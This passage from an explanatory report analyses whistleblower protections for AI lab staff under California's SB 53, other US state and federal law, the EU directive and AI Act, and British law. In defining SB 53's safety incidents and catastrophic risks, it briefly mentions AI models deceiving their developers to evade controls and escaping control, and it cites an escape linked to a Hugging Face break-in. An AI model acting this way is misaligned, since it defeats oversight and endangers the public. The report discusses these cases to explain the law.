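- Joshua Achiam, who had feared for his career when he criticised OpenAI's subpoenas in October 2025, was still at OpenAI nine months later.
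- Three of the seven people who put their names to the 2024 letter signed again in 2026 as lab employees. Neel Nanda was at Google, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had both left OpenAI, were at Anthropic.
- Korbak, Wang and Balesni all signed by name, and OpenAI dismissed them about two months later. They were 3 of its 330 signatories, and its head of safety had signed too, so the signature itself is unlikely to have been the reason.

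These cases count against the idea that the industry blacklists everyone who speaks out. But Achiam, Nanda and the others are established researchers whom several labs would want to hire. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, likewise describes a movement led by elite researchers. A junior engineer, or one whose visa depends on the job, could reasonably conclude that these cases show nothing about her own risk of being blacklisted.

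Public resignations, too, can be read in two ways. Fortune observed that dramatic departures like Jacob Coxon's are not uncommon in the industry, and that most earlier ones were aimed at OpenAI. They show that some insiders will speak out even when it hurts them. But if people feel they have to resign before they can speak, each resignation is also a sign of how constrained their remaining colleagues are.

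Outside critics have mostly kept talking too. Several of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed described the demands to reporters. The greater danger for a small group may be legal costs. An uninsured group such as The Midas Project may have to drop a criticism it believes is true because it could not afford to defend it in court.

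## Which disclosures does American law protect?

American law mostly protects employees who report a suspected violation of the law to the government or to someone with authority in their company. It gives much less protection to people who report a danger that breaks no law, although a few states cover some of these reports. No American statute clearly protects a lab employee who takes a concern about a model to an outside evaluator or a journalist.

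California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, requires the largest AI labs to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework at Ines's lab includes its promise of two weeks' testing, stopping after two days may be illegal, and any employee can report it. If the lab had never made the promise, the short test would have been just as dangerous but probably legal, and Ines would have needed a different kind of protection.

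### Reports of lawbreaking

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects an employee in any industry who discloses information that she has reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. She may disclose it to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Ines's complaint to her manager and her letter to the state official would both qualify. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the section covers only employees, so a contractor's disclosures would not qualify.

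The section also leaves employers free to act against employees who breach trade secret confidentiality, so Ines would be safer telling the official how long the testing lasted than attaching the tests.

California law presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, but the employer can rebut this. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Congress adopt the same rule. It would help Ines, whose lab fired her ten days after her letter.

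Federal law has no general equivalent for private companies. It protects reports about particular subjects, and the most relevant one for a lab is deceiving investors, as Ines's lab might have done if it had told shareholders that it always tests for two weeks. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud or violations of the financial regulator's rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out that these employees could include staff of companies with AI products. Google's parent company and Meta are publicly traded, but the law generally doesn't cover a lab that has not registered its shares.

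The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Neither law protects an employee for raising a danger that the lab has described honestly to its investors.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 protects people before they report. It forbids companies to hinder anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff waive their right to whistleblower awards. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements alleged that they contained a similar waiver.

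### Trade secrets and collective speech

An employee who reports to the government may have to reveal a trade secret, and the lab might sue her for it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes her immune under trade-secret law if she discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity. The immunity does not cover reports to journalists or evaluators, or warnings about legal conduct. It also doesn't stop the lab from firing her, so she would still need a law against retaliation to protect her job.

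The National Labor Relations Act protects private-sector employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Unlike the whistleblower laws, it can protect what they tell the press. The act does not cover supervisors or independent contractors, and what employees say has to relate to their work. It would probably protect five engineers who publicly complained that rushed releases forced them to work through the night, but probably not if they wrote only that the model could help someone build a weapon.

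The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *NLRB v. Electrical Workers* (1953). Technicians in a dispute with the television station that employed them handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes but never mentioned the dispute, and the court upheld their dismissal. OpenAI staff who jointly objected to the 2024 exit terms would have had a better case, because those terms threatened their pay.

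### Dangers that break no law

New York protects the kind of report that section 1102.5 leaves out. Under section 740 of its Labor Law, a worker may report an activity that she reasonably believes poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it is illegal. The section covers employees, former employees and individual contractors. They may tell a supervisor or a public body, such as a regulator, the police or a legislator. Before going to a public body, they normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer and give it time to fix the problem. They can skip that step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence.

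The RAISE Act, New York's law on large AI developers, takes effect in January 2027. San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, reported that the state will rely on its existing law to protect the companies' staff. The RAISE Act still helps staff indirectly, because it gives labs new legal duties and staff can report violations.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, likewise creates duties whose violation employees can report. Employees in Illinois do not have to depend on it for protection, because since 2025 the state's general Whistleblower Act has covered those who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues slightly understate the protection some lab staff already have, because they name New York as the only exception to the rule that state laws protect only reports of illegality.

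Some staff may also have protection because their lab works for the government. Federal law protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing on a contract, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report it to Congress, an inspector general or a manager responsible for investigating, among others. The Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, so their staff could try to use these protections. A lab might argue that the danger was unrelated to its government work, or that its agreement was not the kind of contract the law covers. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect contractors' staff even when a federal employee orders the reprisal, according to the Congressional Record (2026).

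### What SB 53 added in California

Before SB 53, California's general law protected a lab employee only if she could point to a suspected violation. SB 53 lets some employees report a danger alone. It calls them "covered employees", meaning those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death, injury or loss of property.
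- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour is almost certainly covered, but the position of other staff is less clear. The Institute for Law and AI notes that anyone working on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of model weights. A court may eventually have to choose between a broad reading, which could therefore cover a large share of a lab's staff, and a narrow one, which would cover only the people who handle catastrophic risks.

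A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety if it stems from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

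These conditions exclude some serious dangers. If a criminal gang used a model to attack hospital computers, the attack would fall outside the definition because humans directed it, however many patients died. A model that might contribute to 30 deaths in each of ten separate incidents could fall outside it too. The Institute for Law and AI calls the threshold unprecedented and fears that it will deter people from reporting, because it is hard to calculate how many deaths a new kind of risk might cause.

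Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body. Under SB 53, protection would depend on the employee's job and on whether she could reasonably foresee more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 serious casualties. An accurate warning about a smaller attack might not be protected.

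### Reporting channels and remedies under SB 53

A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports of safety incidents. An employee who believes that her lab has illegally failed to report an incident can still report the failure to that office, because the general law protects reports of violations to any government agency.

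California's SB 53 can protect a person who warns of a danger that breaks no law, but the authorities may not be able to do much about it. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the state's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, its Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

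Developers above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its board. The Institute for Law and AI thinks employees who aren't covered can most likely use the channel to report lawbreaking.

An employee may use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. If her fear is sincere but has little basis, and the company discovers who she is and retaliates, she may have no claim even though she used the channel properly.

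An employee who wins can recover damages, and a court can order the lab to stop retaliating while the case continues. SB 53 applies the general law's rules on the burden of proof, which help the employee. It also forbids labs to use contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports. But the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue, so a lawsuit by the employee is the more serious deterrent.

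Some staff may not know whether their employer is subject to the law. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and companies don't always publish how many they used. In January 2026 the Institute for Law and AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed that threshold.

### How contractors lost their protection

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected many more people than the final law, including contractors, company officers and board members. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, had earlier written SB 1047, which would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members but was vetoed. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, in the last weeks before SB 53 passed, limited the new protection to employees in critical safety roles. San Francisco Public Press, which had a grant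 from the Tarbell Center for its reporting, noted that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

The public record does not show who asked for the change. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office told the newspaper it could not name the people involved. The legislature released letters in which opponents strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions, but withheld any direct communications with Wiener. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm from insiders revealing proprietary information.

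Gandhi defended the result even though Encode often opposes the labs and OpenAI had subpoenaed it that summer. He said that if the law protected too many people, more might use it unfairly, and that the labs had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Wiener called SB 53 a balanced, "light touch" bill and said it broke new ground by protecting reports about safety practices that might be legal.

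The law's narrower scope disappointed supporters of the early draft. The Signals Network, which helps technology whistleblowers, said it was concerned that the change threatened transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy objected that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. San Francisco Public Press compared the law with federal protections in aviation, car-making and the railways, which cover contractors and any safety hazard, and found SB 53 weaker on every measure.

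Some of this criticism goes too far. SB 53 can protect employees before harm occurs, although the newspaper's comparison lists it as offering no such protection. A covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic risk, which by definition concerns harm that may happen in the future. The incidents involving actual death or injury mainly help to define whose job is covered. Writing for the governor's expert panel, Bommasani and colleagues described the benefits of protecting contractors and third parties but left the decision to lawmakers, although the newspaper reported this as a recommendation.

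The complaint that SB 53 excludes contractors is harder to answer. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to limit who may receive a report, and SB 53 already does this by directing reports to the authorities or the company itself. A contractor who tells the attorney general about a danger exposes no more than an employee who says the same thing. Gandhi's worry about the number of reports has some merit, since each one takes time to investigate. But labs often hire contractors to attack their models in search of flaws, so the law excludes some of the people most likely to find a danger.

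### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress has considered a broader, nationwide rule. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would also protect those who report a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

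The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Its standard comes from the law that protects federal government employees, and Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up. A vague fear about AI would still not meet the standard. An engineer who had watched a model give working instructions for a poison, and knew that the lab planned to release the model unchanged, would probably meet it.

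Whistleblowers could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general or any member of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or send the dispute to arbitration first.

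Congress has often passed whistleblower laws for particular industries. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces this approach back to a 1978 law on nuclear energy. The AI bill, S. 1792, takes its complaint procedure from aviation law. The Office of Senator Coons (2025), who is one of the bill's sponsors, argued that technology companies know far more about their products' dangers than regulators and independent researchers do.

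The Institute for Law and AI judged in a separate post that the bill met almost all of the group's recommendations, most importantly by covering dangers that break no law. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* also preferred the bill to SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of report while still protecting employers' legitimate interests.

### The same report from three people

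Suppose a safety researcher, an engineer who works on another product, and a contractor discover that a California lab's new model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Each reasonably believes that hundreds of people could die in one attack. The lab knows of the danger and plans to release the model anyway, but it has broken no law. It is large enough for SB 53 to apply and has no government contract. The table shows which disclosures would likely be protected under current law in California ("now") and under S. 1792 ("bill").

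| Who reports | To a manager | To a federal regulator | To an outside evaluator | To a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Now: yes. Bill: yes | Now: yes. Bill: yes | Now: no. Bill: no | Now: no. Bill: no |
| Other engineer | Now: probably not. Bill: yes | Now: probably not. Bill: yes | Now: no. Bill: no | Now: no. Bill: no |
| Contractor | Now: no. Bill: yes | Now: no. Bill: yes | Now: no. Bill: no | Now: no. Bill: no |

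The answer for the engineer is "probably not" rather than "no" because it is unclear who counts as a covered employee. A contractor who had worked full-time for the lab for years might also persuade a court that she was really an employee.

If the three worked in New York instead, state law would already protect their reports to a manager. It would also protect reports to the regulator if they had tried to alert the lab first or the danger was imminent. The bill would therefore change much more for a lab's staff in San Francisco than in New York.

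The right-hand columns would stay the same, because neither the bill nor the two states' laws protect disclosures to private organisations. An employee such as Tomek Korbak, whose job at OpenAI included talking to METR, would have to rely on the terms of that assignment for protection.

### What the federal bill leaves out

Gitau and colleagues, from AIWI and a think tank, the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, support the bill but propose many amendments. Their main objection to its wording is to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they argue requires a whistleblower to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could cite almost any response, however superficial, to argue that the law didn't apply.

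The bill reduces this problem by requiring only that the whistleblower reasonably believe the company had failed to respond. But an engineer who reports a danger before the company has had time to act may not have that belief. She could be safer waiting, when a safety law should encourage her to report promptly. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues suggest, would solve this.

They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, since states have legislated faster than Congress. This could matter for Ines, whose lab may have broken SB 53 by cutting its tests short. S. 1792 covers violations of federal law but not state law, so she would have to argue that the short test was a substantial and specific danger, which is harder to show than a missed deadline.

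The bill also does not cover staff of third-party evaluators. It protects people only from an employer that pays them, so a METR researcher who finds that a lab has misreported test results has no protection from the lab. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and would forbid the lab to retaliate against them.

Sarbanes-Oxley had a similar problem. Two senators who wrote its whistleblower provision complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover employees of subsidiaries. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law also protected employees of a public company's contractors.

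The bill's double back pay is less generous than it sounds, because the bill doesn't mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median engineer's pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court excluded equity, double back pay for one lost year would be between $480,000 and $620,000, roughly what the engineer would have earned anyway. The doubling would replace the lost equity but add almost no penalty. Someone who lost several years of unvested shares could end up far worse off. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes equity, and one recent California decision held that stock options are not wages.

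Many lab employees are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so losing a job can mean leaving the country. A court victory two years later may come too late. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these workers stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while their complaint is pending. The workers would have to make a credible showing that retaliation had put their status at risk, but would not have to win their case first.

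S. 1792 would stop a lab from using a confidentiality agreement to defeat a whistleblower's claim, but it doesn't expressly forbid the lab from asking employees to sign one that appears to ban reporting. An employee who believes the ban is valid may never learn that it is unenforceable. The proposed remedy for this gap follows the SEC's Rule 21F-17 by making it illegal even to attempt to impede a report.

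The most controversial amendment would protect some disclosures to the public, including those to the press, if official channels have failed, if the employee reasonably believes that using them would be futile or lead to retaliation, or if the danger is imminent and serious. It would not cover classified information. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that American law has not let employees go straight to the public in this way. The exception for expected retaliation is also very broad, since many employees could reasonably say they feared it.

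### Should the government pay whistleblowers?

Protection can at best restore what a whistleblower had before. A reward could make up for the risk that protection fails. Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC pays people whose original information leads to sanctions above $1 million between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. S. 1792 contains no rewards.

Some evidence suggests that rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers. In other industries the figure was 14%. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

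The SEC's model would work poorly under today's AI laws, because the reward is a share of a penalty. A lab that releases a dangerous but lawful model pays no penalty, so the person who warned about it would receive nothing. Even if a lab paid SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, a 30% reward would be $300,000, less than the median Anthropic engineer earns in a year. Gitau and colleagues propose fining companies that retaliate up to 1% of their worldwide revenue, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. A share of a fine that large would be a serious incentive, but they don't propose giving whistleblowers a share. They suggest that letting equity vest early could have a similar effect to a reward.

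Rewards might also tempt employees to bypass managers who would have fixed the problem, or to wait for a small violation to grow into a large one. Lawmakers could reduce these risks by paying more to people who report promptly and try internal channels first. A lab could still question a paid whistleblower's motives more easily than an unpaid one's, which is a reason to reward evidence that others can check.

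### Objections to the federal proposals

Labs can reasonably worry about who would receive their secrets. S. 1792 protects a report to any member of Congress, and the Constitution lets members read a document aloud in the chamber without fear of a lawsuit. The details of a model's design would be safer with a regulator that has a duty of confidentiality. Congress could also limit how much technical detail a report may include.

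The bill is also much wider than its purpose suggests, because it defines AI and "employer" so broadly that it would cover a hospital or a bank using machine learning as well as a frontier lab. Thousands of companies with no part in building frontier models would need to learn a new set of rules, though supporters may see the breadth as a strength, since AI can do harm anywhere. In Lawfare's podcast interview *A Right to Warn*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said he saw no downside in the form of a giveaway to industry, and that at most "it doesn't go far enough".

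### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced S. 1792 with bipartisan support in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee the same day. A year later, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed that as the bill's last action. The House has a companion bill.

Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They filed their amendment on 24 June 2026, and the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table" (Congressional Record, 2026). This routine step lets senators take up an amendment later but does not make it part of the bill. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as nearly identical to those of S. 1792. They say the amendment adds contractors, but S. 1792 already includes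 independent contractors.

Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December, combines the defence bill with measures on unrelated subjects, including forests and water. The whistleblower amendment can become law through the defence bill only if the final text includes it.

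The Great American AI Act is a much larger proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page draft for comment in June 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). It has its own whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues praise more cautiously than those in Grassley's bill. In July its sponsors introduced a separate bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the new bill's main requirements as model documentation, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, none of which would itself protect a whistleblower.

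The June draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That could weaken protection in California even if section 1102.5 stayed in force. Ines can report the two-day test as a violation because SB 53 requires her lab to follow its own framework. If Congress suspended that duty without creating an equivalent federal one, the lab could cut the same test short without breaking the law, and she would have only the new federal protections.

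## Which disclosures do European and British law protect?

In the European Union and Britain, a lab's staff can sometimes take a concern to a newspaper and keep their legal protection, which American whistleblower law rarely allows. EU law protects reports of suspected breaches of EU rules, and since 2 August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. British law also protects reports of dangers to health or safety, even when no rule has been broken, but it covers fewer kinds of contractor. Britain also has no obvious regulator for staff to tell about an unsafe AI model.

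### Who the EU directive covers

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive sets minimum standards that each member country must write into its own law and may exceed. Besides employees, the directive covers contractors, job applicants, board members, trainees, former staff and others who learned of a breach through work. If Ines worked in Dublin, her protection would be much the same whether she was an employee or a contractor.

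The directive also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report, and "facilitators", who help a whistleblower in confidence. Koivula and Koch, who explain the directive in a guide for AI whistleblowers, point out that only individuals can be facilitators. A nonprofit that advises Ines would not qualify.

The directive protects third-party evaluators better than the whistleblower bill before the US Congress would. A person may report a breach at any organisation she deals with through her work, so an employee of a European testing firm may report the lab whose model she tests. The directive's examples of retaliation include ending a contract for services early, blacklisting, and damaging someone's reputation on social media, but not withdrawing access to a model. The firm could argue that refusing it access to the next model is still retaliation, since the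 ban covers "any form" of retaliation, but a lab that had never promised access would have a reasonable defence.

### When a whistleblower may go public

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Ines could use this channel or go straight to a national authority. The authority has three months to give her feedback, or six in justified cases.

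She could then go to a newspaper if nobody had taken appropriate action in that time. She could go immediately if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the breach might be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, for example because it risked irreversible damage. A plan to publish a dangerous model's weights might qualify, because the lab could not recall downloaded copies. She could also skip the authority if reporting to it would risk retaliation or was unlikely to work, for instance because the lab might destroy evidence. Koivula and Koch warn that countries have implemented these rules differently and often treat going public as a last resort.

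The directive does not clearly protect a private conversation with an outside expert. Telling METR about the two-day test would not be an internal report, a report to an authority or a public disclosure. European staff who talk to evaluators may therefore have the same problem Tomek Korbak had in California.

### What the lab must prove, and what it cannot put in a contract

A whistleblower who goes to court under the directive has to show only that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". In California, unlike in Dublin, an employee whose lab punishes her more than 90 days after her report must first show that the report contributed to the decision.

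No contract, company policy or arbitration clause can remove these rights. OpenAI's old exit terms could not lawfully have stopped an employee in Dublin from reporting a breach of EU law, but the directive would not have protected her if she had called the company careless in an interview.

The directive also helps with the problem Margaret Mitchell faced at Google, where gathering evidence gave the company a reason to dismiss her. A whistleblower is not liable for obtaining the information she reports unless obtaining it was a crime. If the lab sues her for defamation or for revealing trade secrets, she can ask the court to dismiss the case, provided she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Anyone who knowingly reports false information faces penalties. A separate EU directive deals with lawsuits brought to silence critics, known as SLAPPs.

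### How the AI Act came under the directive

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act, according to a law firm's copy of the amended text, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The article took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers of new general-purpose models had owed duties under the Act since August 2025, so for a year their staff had no clear protection for reporting breaches. Some reports would already have qualified under the directive's older categories, such as product safety, data protection and network security.

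*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date and did not change it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), a law firm's briefing, concludes that the Omnibus left unchanged any date it did not specifically address. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products. Staff cannot report a breach of a duty that does not yet apply, but the delay matters little at frontier labs because their main duties concern general-purpose models.

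Under Article 55 of the Act, developers of the most capable of these models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Ines could reasonably argue that two days of testing for biological weapons was not a proper evaluation. She would not need to be right, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true. The directive also covers conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without breaking its wording. A lab might do this by recording one training run as two to stay below the computing threshold at which the stricter duties normally begin.

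Labs that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply with the AI Act, so a fault in an older model may not yet be a breach. National law can cause delays too. Koivula and Koch reported in 2025 that every member country had formally adopted a whistleblower law, but that the European Commission had found several of them deficient. They also expected some countries to be late in adding the AI Act to their laws. Ireland's law already covers a breach of almost any legal obligation, so such a delay would matter less to staff in Dublin than to staff in a country whose law lists the EU laws it covers.

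### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for reports in November 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Anyone with a professional connection to a developer of such models, or to certain other AI companies, can use it. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's examples, which include current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members.

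They can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets them follow the report's progress and answer investigators' questions without giving a name. The Commission promises a high standard of confidentiality, but it cannot stop a lab from working out who made the report. If only four people knew that the tests had ended after two days, the lab could narrow its search to those four as soon as the AI Office asked about it. The directive still protects a whistleblower whom the lab identifies this way.

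The Commission cannot extend that protection to everyone who uses the tool. When the tool opened, the Commission warned that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act would have no legal protection against retaliation until August 2026. Staff whose jobs fall outside EU law still cannot rely on the directive.

A report also doesn't guarantee an investigation. The AI Office can demand documents from a lab, evaluate its models and fine it. California's officials mostly lack these powers when they receive a warning under SB 53 about a danger that breaks no law. But the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers took effect in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the office enough permanent technical experts but doesn't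 set a number.

The AI Office's silence may also leave a whistleblower unsure when she can go public. The directive protects people who report to an EU body on the same terms as those who report to a national authority, but its three-month deadline applies only to national authorities. Anyone who may later want to go to the press would be safer sending the same report to both the AI Office and a national authority.

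People with no professional connection can use a separate form, described on the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page, but they must identify themselves. A complaint must concern an AI system that the AI Office supervises directly, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. A campaigner could complain about a lab's chatbot, but the form is not meant for complaints about the underlying model.

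### What EU law leaves out

The directive does not protect people who warn about a danger that breaches no EU rule. This gap is fairly small for models already on the European market, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires labs to deal with systemic risks, so ignoring a grave danger would often be a breach in itself.

Unreleased models are a larger problem. The AI Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing is in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that come only from a lab's internal use of a model. An employee in Europe who foresaw an escape like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in might therefore be unable to rely on the AI Act, but she could try the directive's older category of network security.

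Most frontier lab staff work in the United States, where the directive generally does not protect them. The AI Act applies to a Californian lab that sells its model in Europe, but according to Koivula and Koch, the directive protects people only if EU law governs their working relationship. They think it covers people based in the EU even if they have a foreign contract, and people elsewhere who have an EU employment contract. Citizenship makes no difference. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract could send a report through the AI Office's tool but would need American law to protect her job. California's general whistleblower law covers violations of American federal, state and local rules, so it would not cover a breach of the AI Act alone.

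### British law on dangers that break no rule

Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive and still uses its own system. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added rules on protected disclosures to the Employment Rights Act 1996. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, danger to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment, and attempts to conceal any of these.

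A worker who reports a danger to health or safety does not have to identify a broken rule, belong to a safety team or show that more than 50 people could be hurt, as SB 53 may require. If the danger lies in the future, it must be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a possible breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. A lab might argue that this excludes a warning about a 5% chance that its model would help a terrorist. The worker could answer that under the statute the danger must be likely, not the harm, and that a 5% chance of a massacre already puts people in danger.

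British law also covers breaches of foreign law, so an engineer in London can report a breach of the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 as a failure to meet a legal obligation.

How much the worker must prove depends on whom she tells. She has to prove the least if she tells her employer. She may also tell a "prescribed person", a body on an official list, if she reasonably believes that the information is substantially true and within that body's remit. To tell anyone else, she must also not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Unless the problem is exceptionally serious, she must normally also have raised it with her employer or a prescribed person already, or reasonably expect retaliation if she did.

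A tribunal deciding whether a disclosure was reasonable considers who received it. It could therefore find that an engineer acted reasonably in telling METR, if METR had agreed to keep the details secret, but unreasonably in giving the same details to a newspaper. This flexibility partly answers Charlie Bullock's worry about protecting disclosures to just any private group. But an engineer cannot be sure she is protected until a tribunal has ruled.

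The list of prescribed persons has no obvious entry for frontier AI. The Information Commissioner is on it for data protection, but the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, does not appear to be. The Health and Safety Executive is listed for dangers to the public that arise from people's work. A worker might persuade a tribunal that these include dangers from a lab's model, although the Executive mainly regulates workplaces. Members of Parliament are listed too, but only for subjects that another listed body covers.

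### Who counts as a worker in Britain

British law covers employees, agency workers and many contractors who do the work personally. It generally leaves out volunteers and people who run their own business with the lab as a client. In *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that the law did not cover an external job applicant either.

A lab that punishes a worker without dismissing her must show why it did so, and it loses if the disclosure had more than a trivial influence on its decision. Dismissal for a disclosure is automatically unfair, but only if the disclosure was the main reason, and a recently hired employee has to prove that herself. The law sets no cap on compensation. A dismissed employee has seven days to ask a tribunal to order the lab to keep paying her until the case ends.

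A contract term is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. If the restrictions that Google DeepMind's London staff have complained about would prevent such a disclosure, the company cannot enforce that part of them.

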